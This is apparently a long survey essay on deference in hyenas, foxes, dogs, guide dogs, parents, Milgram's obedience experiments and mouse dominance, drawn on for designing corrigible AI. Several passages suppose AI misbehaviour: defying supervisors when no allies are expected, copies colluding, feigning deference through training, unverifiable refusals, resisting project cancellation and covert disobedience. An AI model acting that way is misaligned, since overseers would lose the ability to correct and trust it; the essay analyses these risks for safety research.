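Spotted hyenas live in clans of up to 130 animals. Females usually stay in the clan for life, while most males leave as adults and join another. A young hyena takes the rank just below its mother and above its older siblings. The young of many Old World monkeys, including macaques and baboons, do the same.

Hyenas learn these ranks. According to Strauss (2019), in *Social Inequality and Its Dynamics in Spotted Hyenas*, cubs at the communal den first establish dominance among themselves largely regardless of their mothers' ranks. By the time they leave the den, at 8 to 12 months, their order closely matches their mothers'. At about 18 months, a young female can consistently dominate adult females from lower-ranking families.

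Biologists call rank among hyenas convention-based because it depends on a rule about birth rather than on fighting ability. Goldman reports in *Hyena Society Stability Has Last Laugh* that observers in Kenya repeatedly saw a smaller hyena come to dominate a larger one. High rank brings more food and more surviving cubs, so it is puzzling that large, low-born hyenas accept low rank.

### Allies who need not turn up

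Vullioud, Davidian and colleagues (2019), in *Social support drives female dominance in the spotted hyaena*, investigated why females dominate males in the Ngorongoro Crater in Tanzania. They used 21 years of records covering 4,133 contests among 748 hyenas from eight clans. For two hyenas of the same clan, a program predicted which one each of the other members would support, using family trees and earlier observations of who helped whom. For hyenas of different clans, the researchers estimated support from how close each animal was to its own clan. They then analyzed support, sex and body mass together in one statistical analysis.

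The hyena with more predicted support won almost every time, according to *Friends over muscles*, a summary by team members Höner and Davidian. CNRS News' *Hyena Girl Power Explained* (2018) quotes another member, François Rousset, as saying that body mass had practically no effect. The predicted allies did not have to step in. Höner and Davidian think the outcome depends on how confident a hyena is of getting help if it needs it.

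A stronger animal may yield even when its rival has only a small chance of getting help. Suppose a large hyena would beat a smaller rival 80% of the time, but only 10% of the time if the rival's relatives joined in. With the payoffs used earlier for animal contests, where winning is worth 4 and losing is worth -10, fighting pays off only if the chance of winning is above about 71%. The large hyena should yield if the relatives would come more than about one time in eight.

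In a second 2019 study, *Social alliances improve rank and fitness in convention-based societies*, Strauss and Holekamp examined what happens when the convention breaks down. They analysed 12,505 aggressive interactions among 249 adult females in four Kenyan clans over 27 years. About 78% of females took exactly the rank that the two rules predicted. Reversals, in which one female overtook another, occurred in only 13.7% of yearly rank assignments, though 43% of females moved up or down this way at some point in their lives.

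In 533 cases, two female hyenas joined forces against a third. The pair outranked their target in 464 of these cases and ranked below her in 33. Attacks on a higher-ranking female were closely linked to reversals. In 22 of the 33 cases, at least one attacker overtook the target that year or the next. A lower-ranking target overtook one or both of her attackers in that period in only 2 of the 464 cases. Females that often fought alongside their three main allies were also more likely to rise in rank, though this association became much weaker when the researchers left out the two hyenas whose rank had changed the most. These analyses included no measure of size, so the evidence that size hardly matters comes from Tanzania.

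One of the Kenyan females, Waffles, was the lowest-ranking in her clan and physically unremarkable. PBS's *For Hyenas, Climbing the Social Ladder is Easier with Friends* reports that she rose to the top within a year with her allies' help. In a typical challenge, two females with bristling tails walk shoulder to shoulder towards a superior, who either stands her ground or tucks her tail and crouches.

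Hyenas that join a fight nearly always side with the higher-ranking animal. High rank is therefore a good reason to expect support, and that expectation helps preserve the rank.

### What allies do not explain

Researchers at the Mara Hyena Project in Kenya doubted that social support fully explains why female spotted hyenas dominate males. *Evaluating drivers of female dominance in the spotted hyena* (2022) compares adult females, immigrant males, which have left their relatives, and adult natal males, which still live with theirs. If support were the only cause, natal males should behave much like females. The table gives values for each group of males relative to females, where 1 means no difference.

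| | Natal males | Immigrant males |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of unprovoked aggression | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Rate of unprovoked submission | 1.71 | 1.61 |
| Odds that a female submits when attacked | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Odds of having help in an attack | 2.6 | 3.6 |

The first two rows suggest that males yield more readily than females, whether or not they have relatives nearby. Even in their first year, males submitted more often than females when another hyena attacked them. The third row fits the ally explanation better, since the figure for natal males does not differ reliably from 1. The last row seems to contradict that explanation, because females had help less often than males and easily dominated immigrant males without it. But the researchers acknowledged that a female may rarely need to use support that other hyenas expect her to have. Their study also left out meetings between clans, which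 the Tanzanian study had included.

An adult female hyena can give way to a younger or smaller female from a higher-ranking family. This is a better example of the strong deferring to the weak than any inborn tendency of males to yield to females, because females are on average slightly heavier than males. But family determines both a hyena's likely allies and the rank that others have learned to respect, so it is hard to tell from observation alone whether an animal yields because it judges that the other's allies might help or out of habit.

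In an older study, *Experimental rank reversals among peers in Macaca fuscata* (1988), Chapais and Larose put young Japanese macaques of similar age from three families together in small groups. They then added the mother or older sister of one low-ranking monkey. With this ally present, the low-ranking monkey came to outrank the others, which had dominated it all their lives. When the experimenters removed the ally, all five of the new rank orders held.

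Those monkeys deferred to a peer whose protector had gone, though they had no established habit of doing so. Chapais and Larose attributed this to the risk of fighting an opponent of similar size. The losers also had no relatives to form a coalition with. The result supports the idea that an order can outlast the force that created it when neither side has a clear advantage, but the experiment did not test whether a much stronger monkey would have kept yielding.

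Occasionally a macaque does use force against an established superior. Live Science reports that a female called Yakei beat up Nanchu, a 31-year-old male who had led their troop for five years, and took his place. Such takeovers by females are very rare in Japanese macaques. Nanchu had kept his rank into old age, though, and an observer a year earlier might have thought it was safe.

An AI would be in a position like the hyena's if it expected other people, institutions or AI systems to side with its supervisors. That could be a useful safeguard. But an AI that was better than a hyena at predicting when help would come could defy its supervisors when it expected none, and it might recruit allies of its own, as Waffles did. Copies of the same model could be especially likely to support one another.

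### Foxes bred for tameness

A weaker animal's allies deter a stronger one from taking what it still wants, whereas breeding can change what an animal wants.

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began selecting silver foxes for tameness at an institute in Novosibirsk. His colleague Lyudmila Trut described the results in 1999. The experiment started with 30 males and 100 females, most of them from a commercial fur farm in Estonia. Once a month, starting when a pup was a month old, an experimenter offered it food by hand while trying to stroke it. The experimenters gave each pup a final grade for tameness at seven or eight months. Foxes in the lowest class fled or bit, those in the middle class let people touch them but showed no friendliness, and those in the top class wagged their tails and whined.

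By the sixth generation some pups were whimpering for attention and licking the experimenters, so Belyaev's team added a higher tameness class, the "domesticated elite". It contained 18% of pups in the tenth generation, 35% in the twentieth, and 70 to 80% by the time Trut wrote. The foxes had no training and spent little time with people, which makes it less likely that they had learned to be friendly.

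Selection was very strict, with only about 4 or 5% of males and 20% of females becoming parents. Trut reported that genes accounted for about 35% of the variation in how defensively foxes reacted to the experimenter. In the standard formula, the change in one generation equals the heritable share of the variation multiplied by the gap between the chosen parents and the average. If tameness follows a bell curve, parents selected this strictly are about 1.7 standard deviations tamer than average, so their offspring should be tamer by 0.35 × 1.7, or about 0.6 standard deviations. The average pup would then be tamer than nearly three quarters of the previous generation. In practice, progress slows as the useful variation runs out, but this calculation shows how a few decades could be enough.

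Kathryn Lord and colleagues objected in 2020 that the Novosibirsk foxes had not started out wild. Their ancestors came from fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had been breeding foxes since the late nineteenth century, and some of those farm foxes were already friendly or had white patches. Lord's team mainly disputed the claim that selection for tameness alone had produced the floppy ears, white patches and other traits common in domestic animals. The foxes' farm history also means that the experiment can't show how long it takes to tame a wild fox, but it gives no reason to doubt that selection made them tamer. Farm foxes that nobody selected for tameness stayed wary of people, and a separate line bred for aggression became more aggressive.

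The experimenters selected foxes that enjoyed human company but never tested whether a fox would give up something it wanted because a person told it to. An affectionate fox might still steal food. The foxes were also weaker than their handlers and lived in cages.

AI training resembles this selection fairly closely, because developers repeatedly strengthen whatever behaviour scores well. It can also be much faster than breeding, with thousands of rounds in a day. But a month-old fox does not know that its behaviour in the test decides whether it will breed, so it has no reason to pretend. An AI that understood its training might behave deferentially only to get through it.

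### Dogs that wait for people

People have lived with dogs for at least 15,000 years, and a large dog is stronger than many of the people it obeys. Friederike Range, Zsófia Virányi and their colleagues at the Wolf Science Center in Austria have studied how dogs differ from wolves in this respect. They hand-raise both in the same way and then keep them in packs, so upbringing is less likely to explain differences in behaviour.

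In 2015 Range and colleagues gave pairs of wolves and pairs of dogs food that one animal could monopolise. Low-ranking wolves challenged their partners and often got to eat, but low-ranking dogs mostly stayed back while the higher-ranking dog ate. Dogs therefore seemed to yield to their own kind more readily than wolves did, which counts against the common idea that domestication had made dogs more tolerant than wolves in general.

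Dogs did worse than wolves at working together. In 2017 Sarah Marshall-Pescini and colleagues placed food on a tray that moved only if two animals pulled both ends of a rope at once. Pairs of wolves succeeded in 100 of 416 attempts, and pairs of dogs in 2 of 472. The dogs may have been trying to avoid a conflict over the rope.

The dogs had no such trouble with a human partner. Range and colleagues reported in 2019 that 15 wolves and 12 dogs cooperated with people about equally well on a similar task. The wolves tended to make the first move, while the dogs tended to wait and follow the person. Based on results like these, the group proposed the deferential behaviour hypothesis, which holds that people selected dogs for deference by favouring animals that avoided conflict with humans and accepted them as leaders.

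The hypothesis fits the experiments, but they involved few animals at one centre, and a dog that waits for a person may be less confident about the task than a wolf. No one recorded how people chose their dogs over thousands of years, but they presumably killed or drove away dogs that attacked them, which would have had much the same effect as Belyaev's grades.

Dogs still bite people, though they rarely kill them. From a telephone survey of American households in 2001 to 2003, researchers estimated that dogs bit about 4.5 million people a year and that about one victim in five needed medical attention. With roughly 65 million dogs in the country at the time, that was about 7 bites a year for every 100 dogs. American death certificates for 2011 to 2021 list 468 deaths attributed to dogs, or about 43 a year, around one for every two million dogs.

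Most dogs could seriously hurt someone on any day and don't, which is a good record for a deference drive. But selection over thousands of generations, individual training and the removal of dangerous animals have still not brought the number of bites close to zero. And unlike a failure in one dog, a flaw in an AI model could affect every copy at once.

### How a guide dog learns to refuse

A guide dog that always obeyed would be dangerous. A blind person who hears no traffic may tell the dog to go forward as a quiet electric car approaches, and the dog has to stay where it is. Trainers call this intelligent disobedience.

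Guide dog trainers teach obedience first. The dog learns to walk forward on command, turn left and right, and stop at kerbs. Trainers then take it to a road where a colleague is driving a car. As the car comes close, the trainer stops sharply and steps back with the dog, and repeats this until the dog stops or backs away by itself. Next the trainer orders the dog forward while the car is approaching. If the dog refuses, it gets praise or food. If it obeys, the car stops short and they try again. Trainers use similar exercises for station platforms and holes in the pavement. Before a dog qualifies, a blindfolded instructor usually walks with it.

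The dog has little discretion. The handler decides where they are going and listens to the traffic to judge when to cross. If the dog refuses to advance, it does not choose another route or lead its handler home, and the handler can investigate, wait or give a new command. The dog has learned to refuse an order to advance when it detects one of a few kinds of hazard, which does not require a theory of its handler's welfare.

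A designer of corrigible AI could copy one feature of this training. The dog may refuse an order to go, but its trainers never teach it to refuse an order to stop. An AI built this way could decline to delete a customer database but would still let its supervisors halt whatever it was doing. The rule is more complicated for an AI than for a dog, because stopping halfway through a database transfer can also do damage.

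A guide dog also perceives hazards its handler can't, as a highly capable AI might. But guide dogs learn to refuse unsafe commands from sighted trainers, who know whether each refusal was correct. If an AI refused an order because of a danger no human could recognise, its trainers would have no comparable way to tell a justified refusal from a mistaken or dishonest one.

### Parents and infants

The care of human babies is probably the clearest natural case of the strong serving the weak. A baby can't use force or call on allies, but its crying gets adults out of bed several times a night. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has cited this relationship in proposing that AI be given maternal instincts.

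Parental care evolved because children carry their parents' genes. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton showed that a gene for helping relatives can spread if rB is greater than C, where r is the relatedness between the helper and the relative, B is how much the help increases the relative's reproduction, and C is how much it reduces the helper's. For a parent and child r is one half, so a gene for helping a child can spread when the child gains more than twice what the parent loses.

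But animals rely on cues rather than detecting genes. A ewe learns her lamb's smell in the first hours after birth and then butts strange lambs away. Shepherds can get her to accept an orphan by dressing it in the skin of her dead lamb. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick several times its own weight. Nick Davies and colleagues reported in 1998 that the chick's rapid begging call sounds like a whole brood of young warblers. If an AI cared for people because of some equally crude cue, anyone who could imitate the cue could exploit the AI.

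Even a parent raising its own young does not give them everything they want. In 1974 the American biologist Robert Trivers worked out how much parent and infant should disagree. Suppose another month of nursing would raise an infant's chance of survival by 10 percentage points but lower that of the mother's next infant by 15. The mother is equally related to both, so she does better by stopping. The infant shares only half its genes with a full sibling, so the sibling's loss is genetically equivalent to a loss of 7.5 points for the infant, which does better if she continues. Trivers used this conflict to explain why young animals often protest at weaning.

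In *Mother Nature* (1999), the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy argued that a human mother's commitment to a newborn depends on her circumstances, especially on whether others will help her. In some European cities in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, parents left a large share of newborns at foundling homes, where most died. In the 1980s, Martin Daly and Margo Wilson examined accounts of 60 societies and found that the usual reasons for killing a newborn were that the husband was not the father, the baby was ill or deformed, or the mother could not raise it, perhaps because she had twins or no man to support her.

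An infant's weakness may give it no protection from unrelated adults. Male lions and male langur monkeys that take over a group often kill infants fathered by their predecessors, and the mothers then become fertile again sooner.

Parental care seems able to operate without kinship. Adoptive parents often care for unrelated children all their lives. A virgin female rat usually avoids or attacks newborn pups, but after about a week in their company she begins to gather and shelter them. Natural selection preserved the drive to care because it usually benefited relatives. That reason does not apply to an AI, which shares no genes with people, but a programmer could write the drive into an AI directly and try to stop later training from weakening it. The programmer would also have to leave out the conditions under which real parents withdraw care, such as scarcity or the arrival of other dependants.

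Care of this kind would still fall short of corrigibility. A father who takes scissors from a screaming two-year-old acts out of love, but he overrules her, and he would not let her decide when he should stop being her father. Most parents also expect their children to grow up, learn to judge for themselves and stop needing care, while people supervising a superintelligent AI might depend on its care indefinitely.

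## The obedience experiments re-examined, 2006 to 2026

No ethics committee would now approve Milgram's procedure as he ran it, and for about thirty years hardly anyone tried to repeat it. Psychologists who returned to it in the 2000s wanted to know whether people would still obey. They also disagreed about what the people who went to 450 volts had thought they were doing, which has proved harder to answer.

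### Stopping at 150 volts

The American psychologist Jerry Burger used Milgram's own records to find a way round the ethical problem. In the version where the learner mentions a heart condition, 33 of the 40 participants carried on after he first demanded to be let out, at 150 volts, and 26 of those 33 (79%) went to the end. An experimenter can therefore stop everyone at 150 volts and still learn most of what the rest of the session would have shown.

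*Replicating Milgram* (Burger, 2009) describes sessions held in 2006 with 70 adults. Each session ended when the participant refused to continue or began to read the next question after the learner demanded to be released. A clinical psychologist had interviewed the volunteers and turned away more than a third of them as too vulnerable to stress. Burger also cut the sample shock from 45 volts to 15 and told participants three times that they could leave and keep the money. In the ordinary version, 28 of 40 were ready to go on, five fewer than in Milgram's, a difference that could be due to chance. If 79% of the 28 had then gone to the end, as in Milgram's version, about 22 of the 40 (55%) would have reached 450 volts.

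The part of that estimate that concerns behavior after 150 volts relies on data from 1962. Nobody in 2006 went past 150 volts, so participants who said they would go on had not yet heard the screams at 270 volts. Elms (2009), who had worked on the original experiments, makes a related objection in *Obedience Lite*. He thinks Burger removed much of the stress that made Milgram's results interesting.

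In Burger's other version, a second teacher, who secretly worked for Burger, began the session and refused to continue at 90 volts. The participant then took over. Nineteen of 30 participants were still ready to go past 150 volts. Miller notes in *Reflections on “Replicating Milgram” (Burger, 2009)* that the defiant example did not significantly reduce obedience. In Milgram's version with two rebels, only 4 of 40 participants had continued to the end. The results may differ because Burger's participants saw one rebel instead of two, or because that rebel quit before the learner had asked to leave.

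Dariusz Doliński, Tomasz Grzyb and colleagues repeated the shortened experiment in Poland and reported in 2017 that 72 of 80 people pressed all ten switches up to 150 volts. This 90% is not comparable to Milgram's 65%, though newspapers set the two side by side. Milgram counted people who went on to press another twenty switches, and Burger counted those who went on after the learner's demand to be released. The Polish team counted people who pressed the tenth switch, which in Milgram's sessions came before the demand.

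The learner's demand to stop matters a good deal. *Identifying Systematic Disobedience in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Packer, 2008) combined eight of Milgram's experiments and found that in all eight, participants were most likely to quit at 150 volts, when the learner first made that demand. Experiments with less obedience overall had more refusals at 150 volts, but not at any other point. The learner's increasingly desperate cries had no similar effect. Participants who quit seem to have responded mostly to his demand, rather than to evidence of how much he was suffering. Those who continued past his first demand usually ignored the later ones too.

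A clear request to stop is thus more likely than visible distress to trigger disobedience, but it often fails. In one version of the experiment, the learner said beforehand that he would take part only if he could leave when he wanted. Sixteen of 40 participants still continued to the maximum shock, compared with 25 of 40 when he set no such condition.

### All the versions together

The comparison above comes from the pooled analysis by Nick Haslam and two co-authors, which covers 21 of Milgram's 23 versions. They count 323 fully obedient participants out of 740, or 43.6%. The familiar figure of two thirds describes only a few versions. But 43.6% isn't a natural rate of human obedience either, since it depends on which versions Milgram happened to choose.

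Pooling is more useful for comparing causes. The strongest influence was whether the experimenter told participants to raise the voltage. When he did, 49% went to the end, compared with 12% when he left the level open. Personal ties also mattered, as only 3 of 20 participants finished in a version, left out of Milgram's book, where the learner was their friend or relative. Women obeyed as often as men, with 26 of 40 going to the end. The learner's stipulation beforehand that he could leave had no reliable effect after accounting for the other differences, though only one version included it.

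The analysis also weakens Milgram's conclusion about legitimacy. Few participants followed a volunteer who took charge on his own initiative, and Milgram attributed this to the man's lack of authority. Haslam and colleagues think obedience more likely fell because the experimenter had left the shock level open. More than half of participants obeyed a volunteer whom the experimenter had formally put in charge. Their model associates illegitimate authority with slightly more obedience, which they suspect is a by-product of overlap between the factors. Because there were so few versions of the experiment, and each changed several things at once, the data can't separate the effect of a man's right to give orders from the effect of his giving them.

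### Whether participants believed in the shocks

After the experiments, Milgram sent participants a questionnaire that asked whether they had believed the shocks were real. In his 1974 book he reported that 56% said they had fully believed it and another 24% had doubts but thought the shocks were probably real. He concluded that about four in five had accepted the cover story.

Among the same respondents, 62.5% of those who had defied the experimenter said they had fully believed they were hurting the learner, against 47.9% of those who had obeyed. Those percentages imply that, over all versions, about 37% of the full believers continued to the highest shock, compared with about 52% of everybody else. In 2020, Gina Perry and colleagues published further evidence from an analysis by Milgram's assistant Taketo Murata, which Milgram had never published. In 18 of the 23 versions, participants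 who fully believed they were hurting the learner had given lower shocks on average than those who didn't.

So some of the obedience probably came from people who suspected that nobody was being hurt. But if belief was related to obedience in the standard version as it was across all versions, about 59% of the participants who fully believed someone was being hurt still went to 450 volts, compared with 65% of all participants in that version.

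Even that correction depends on the answers being accurate. Someone who had shocked a screaming man up to the maximum level had a good reason to remember doubting that the shocks were real. Participants also answered after learning that the shocks were fake, when it was easy to think they had known all along.

Milgram's defenders cite his participants' sweating and trembling as proof that they believed the shocks were real. Mel Slater and colleagues weakened that argument in 2006 with a virtual reality version of the experiment, suggesting that people can be distressed by a situation they know isn't real. All 34 participants knew the learner was a computer-generated woman, but those who could see and hear her still showed signs of bodily stress, and some of them stopped early.

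### Helping science

Alexander Haslam (not the Haslam of the pooled analysis) and Stephen Reicher think Milgram misunderstood his participants' motives. In their account, which they call engaged followership, participants gave the shocks because they identified with science and with the experimenter as its representative, and thought they were helping with something worthwhile. They stopped when they identified more with the learner.

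Part of the evidence comes from a questionnaire in Milgram's archive at Yale. In it, 84% of former participants said they were glad to have taken part, and many wrote that they were happy to contribute to research. But Milgram had already sent them a report explaining how valuable the research was, so some of their enthusiasm may have come from him. Haslam and Reicher also asked people to read descriptions of 15 versions of the experiment and judge whom a participant would identify with. Obedience had been higher in the versions where readers expected participants to identify more with the experimenter.

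Their best-known argument is that the experimenter's orders worked worst, when they should have worked best if participants had become instruments of his will. Of his four prods, only the last, which told the participant that he had no other choice, was plainly an order. When Burger and two colleagues went back to the recordings of the 2006 sessions, they found that the prods worked less well the more they resembled orders, and that nobody who heard the fourth went on.

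The prods always came in the same order, so only people who had already resisted three times heard the fourth. In a 2014 experiment, Haslam, Reicher and Megan Birney therefore gave each participant only one prod. The participants worked online, choosing unpleasant adjectives to describe a series of groups that became steadily more likeable. They kept going longest when told that the experiment required it, and gave up soonest when told that they had no choice. This design removes the effect of order, but insulting a group on a web page is very different from shocking a man who is begging to be released.

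*Shock Treatment* came closer to the original by using 14 professional actors, who stayed in character and didn't know what would happen. The actors went further in the versions where Milgram's participants had gone further, and nearly all refused after the fourth prod. How strongly they identified with the experimenter relative to the learner also predicted how far they went. These results support the theory only modestly, because the 14 actors were spread over five versions and each was playing a part.

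Birney and colleagues reported a more demanding series of tests in 2023. They used the online task again, telling some participants that it would advance neuroscience and others that it would advance social science. They expected people to see neuroscience as more scientific. The neuroscience group completed more of the unpleasant task in the first two studies but not in the third, which the researchers ran in the spring of 2020. They suggested that the pandemic had raised the standing of social science. That may be right, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results.

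Grzyb and Doliński (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, doubt most of this. They point out that the experts in Haslam and Reicher's rating study expected participants in the standard version to identify more with the learner than with the experimenter, yet most participants in that version obeyed. They also cite their own experiment, in which obedience was just as high when the memory test was supposedly for commercial marketing. If people were giving shocks for the sake of science, they should have been less willing to do so for an advertiser.

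Those who interpret the results as obedience have two answers to the argument about the fourth prod, which told participants they had no choice. First, a polite request from a professor can work as an order. Second, telling people they have no choice breaks a promise that they may leave at any time, which could itself provoke refusal. The second answer fits Burger's sessions better than Milgram's, because Burger's participants had heard that promise three times, while Milgram had told his only that the money was theirs whatever happened.

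Another set of answers is hard to reconcile with Milgram's own account, in which obedient people hand their responsibility to the authority. Participants divided responsibility for the learner's suffering among three people. Obedient participants assigned 38% to the experimenter, 36% to themselves and 25% to the learner, while defiant ones assigned 39%, 48% and 13%. Both groups held the experimenter about equally responsible, but the obedient participants blamed themselves less and the learner more. Grzyb and Doliński caution that participants answered after the session, when they may have felt differently from how they felt while giving the shocks.

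A third explanation is that participants were afraid of confronting the experimenter. Milgram had noticed that people feared seeming arrogant or rude if they refused face to face. Grzyb and Doliński cite a 2024 analysis that divided his versions of the experiment by whether stopping required a direct clash with the experimenter. An average of 55% of participants continued to the end in versions that required a clash, compared with 11% in the others. This fits the behavior of participants who told the experimenter by telephone that they were raising the voltage while they pressed the lowest switch.

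These motives have different consequences for someone designing a deference drive. An agent that cooperates because it believes in the project has a reason to resist when its supervisors cancel the project. An agent that merely dislikes open conflict will look for a way to disobey without provoking it.

### What the tapes recorded

Yale also holds audio recordings of Milgram's sessions. The psychologist David Kaposi listened to 140 of them and describes them in the Open University article *'Please continue'*. The experimenter used the mildest prod, "Please continue", nearly as often as the other three together, and it almost always worked. He hardly tried to inspire or bully participants, and when he tried to argue, they tended to leave at once.

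One woman had just given 405 volts and heard nothing from the next room, where the learner had been screaming earlier. She asked whether the experimenter thought the learner was all right. He replied only with the usual two words, and after a silence she announced 420 volts. Kaposi regards refusing to acknowledge her question as a kind of violence against the participant. A plainer reading is that her question gave the experimenter a chance to share her concern, and when he didn't, she had to press the point or drop it.

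Kaposi and David Sumeghy then examined what participants did between prods. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes their study, published in *Political Psychology*. Kaposi and Sumeghy checked every shock in 136 complete recordings, from four versions close to the standard one, against the instructions. For each shock, the participant had to read the question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the switch and read out the correct answer. Skipping a step counted as a violation, as did carrying it out in a way that defeated its purpose, such as reading a question while the learner was screaming and couldn't hear it.

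The fully obedient participants all pressed every switch, but none followed the procedure throughout. On average, 48.4% of their sequences contained a violation, or 14 to 15 of the thirty. Among participants who eventually quit, the figure was 30.6% before they stopped complying, and several had committed no violations. Violations were rare while the learner was quiet, rose steeply once he began to protest, and stayed high after he fell silent. The most common violation was reading questions over his screams, which made a wrong answer and another shock almost certain. The experimenter seldom corrected violations.

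The people who went furthest were worse at running the memory test than the people who walked out, though both of the main theories predict that obedient people would try to run it well. In Milgram's agentic state, an obedient person stops judging the purpose of the work but still cares about doing it well. Engaged followers care about the science, and a memory test that the learner can't hear is useless to science.

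The gap between 48.4% and 30.6% is hard to interpret because quitters left before the worst of the protests. If everyone broke the rules in 2 of the first 10 shocks and in 60% of the later ones, a participant who gave all 30 shocks would have violations in 14 of them (47%), while one who quit after 15 would have violations in 5 (33%). That gap is about as large as the real one, even though the two participants would have behaved identically until one quit. Only a comparison at the same voltages could show that obedient participants were more careless.

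The participants' failure to follow the procedure doesn't depend on that comparison, but it doesn't establish their motive. A participant who talked over the screams might have been trying to drown them out or finish quickly, or might have been too upset to remember the instructions. Even someone devoted to science can do sloppy work under stress. An audio recording also doesn't capture glances, nods or gestures, so an experimenter who seems to have ignored a mistake might have responded to it silently.

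Anyone who judged these participants only by the switches they pressed would have recorded perfect obedience. They did the part of the job that the experimenter insisted on but neglected the part that gave it a purpose, and he said nothing. Supervisors could similarly misjudge an AI's deference if they measured it by a single conspicuous act.

### Teaching before testing

Grzyb and Doliński also tested the idea that a real teacher might feel partly to blame for a pupil's mistakes and be less willing to punish them. Milgram called his participants teachers, but Grzyb and Doliński think "examiners" would be more accurate, because the job was mainly to check answers and punish mistakes.

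In the experiment, the learner had to memorise eight pairs of syllables. Forty participants taught him for about eight minutes, until he was answering quickly and correctly, and then tested him with the shock generator. Another forty tested him after he had studied the list alone, whereas Milgram's participants had at least read the word pairs to the learner before the test. Sessions went no further than 150 volts, and the learner cried out but never demanded to be released.

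Nine of the 40 teachers refused to press all ten switches, compared with 4 of the 40 examiners. A difference that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13), and the researchers' Bayesian analysis leaned towards no difference. But the experimenter had to prod the teachers more often, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). Other researchers have found that participants who needed prodding early in Milgram's sessions were more likely to quit later, so more teachers might have refused in a longer experiment.

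Teaching the learner also meant getting to know him, which might explain the result. Grzyb and Doliński doubt this, because time spent with the learner had no effect on obedience in their earlier studies. They accept that a proper check would have the pair do something unrelated together first, such as a jigsaw puzzle. They also did not ask participants how responsible they felt, so the mechanism is still a guess.

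### What an order does to the person who obeys

The Belgian neuroscientist Emilie Caspar avoids the problem of disbelief by using real shocks. Her volunteers work in pairs and take turns giving and receiving shocks that are painful but tolerable. The person giving the shocks earns a few pence for each one. In some trials that person decides freely whether to shock the other, and in others the experimenter gives an order.

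In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016) measured how far people feel that an action is their own by asking them to estimate short delays. People judge the interval between an action and its result to be shorter when the action was deliberate than when they did not intend the movement. Volunteers pressed a key, heard a tone 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds later, and estimated the delay. Their estimates averaged 370 milliseconds when they had chosen freely and 437 milliseconds when they had acted on orders, which was about the same as for passive movements.

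A second experiment recorded electrical activity in the brain and found a weaker response to the same tone after ordered actions than after free ones. Volunteers also rated themselves 87% responsible when free and 35% when under orders. The loss of felt responsibility that Milgram proposed therefore seems at least partly real, and not just an excuse people make afterwards. The loss was no greater when the action did harm, and an order not to give a shock had a similar effect, so people seem to feel less involved in whatever they do on instruction.

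The time estimates are an indirect measure, and some psychologists think they reflect a belief about cause and effect more than a sense of agency. Later studies using other measures had similar results. *Obeying orders reduces vicarious brain activation towards victims' pain* (2020) reports that volunteers in a brain scanner rated the shocks they gave as less painful for the victim when they were following orders, although they knew the intensity was the same. Brain activity was also lower under orders in regions associated with empathy and in a pattern associated with guilt.

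*Only giving orders?* applied the time measure to people who commanded someone else to act, to test whether they feel the responsibility that the person obeying has lost. They also showed a weaker sense of agency than people who acted for themselves by choice, so perhaps nobody in a chain of command fully feels that the action is theirs.

None of this proves that a weaker sense of agency causes obedience. To study that, Caspar needed people who disobeyed. In *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (2021), she writes that only 27 of about 800 earlier volunteers (3.3%) had disobeyed her. Twenty-one refused to give shocks, three did the opposite of whatever she said, and three gave shocks after she had told them not to.

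In experiments that paid volunteers for each shock they gave, an order to withhold a shock cost them money. Nearly everyone obeyed these orders. This comes closer than Milgram's experiments to testing whether people will stop when told to, even if they would rather go on. But the loss was only a few pence, and most people had no great wish to hurt their partner.

For the new study, Caspar moved out of the room and gave recorded orders through headphones. She tried six versions, each with 30 volunteers. Of the 179 whose data she used, 108 said they had deliberately disobeyed. They refused 43% of the orders to shock when she gave no reason for the experiment, and 20% when she said it would help interpret brain measurements. Paying €0.05 for each shock lowered refusals from 45% to 25%. Volunteers who felt more responsible, and worse about the shocks, refused more often.

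A scientific purpose made people more obedient, as engaged followership would predict. Of the 70 explanations that obedient volunteers gave, 31 mentioned helping the research, and the same number mentioned respect for authority. Yet volunteers who identified more with the experimenter were no more obedient than the rest. An earlier comparison of young Rwandans seems to support the theory, although Caspar cites it as further evidence against it. Those tested in Rwanda identified more with the experimenter and disobeyed less than those tested in Belgium. Most volunteers in this research have been students, and *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* suggests that orders may matter less to students than to soldiers, whose work depends on following orders.

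Caspar's absence from the room may have made the largest difference. In the 2016 experiments, the experimenter stood beside the volunteer and watched. Of the six new versions, the one that offered a reason, a payment and some trials with a free choice had the fewest volunteers disobey, but even there 8 of 30 did, about eight times the earlier rate. Caspar had also changed other things, including the proportion of orders to shock. The volunteers knew she would find out if they disobeyed, because the computer still recorded every key press, but they didn't have to refuse to her face.

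## Brain circuits for yielding in mice, 2011 to 2026

Caspar's brain recordings showed that people process an ordered action differently from a free one, but they did not show that this difference makes anyone obey. Neuroscientists can test for causes more directly in mice, by switching a small group of cells on or off, or destroying it, and seeing whether an animal that used to back down stops doing so.

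### A tube and a drinking spout

Most of this research uses the tube test. Two mice enter opposite ends of a tube too narrow for them to pass each other, so one pushes forward and the other backs out. According to *Behavioral tests for the assessment of social hierarchy in mice*, early versions used hungry mice and rewarded the winner with food. Hailan Hu's group found that hunger made no significant difference and stopped using the food reward. A slit in the tube lets researchers record from a mouse's brain, or shine light into it, during the contest.

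Researchers often keep four males in a cage and test all six pairs. If a coin toss decided each pair, three in eight tournaments would still produce a linear ranking, so one day's results are weak evidence of a real hierarchy. The evidence is stronger if the same mice keep winning on later days.

Some laboratories score the contests with Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. De Paula Cunha Almeida, Cum and colleagues describe one version in *Prefrontal and Subcortical c-Fos Mapping of Reward Responses across Competitive and Social* (2025). Every mouse starts at 1,000 points, and when two equally rated mice compete, the winner takes 10 points from the loser. A mouse rated 1,100 gains about 5 points for beating one rated 900 but drops about 15 if it loses.

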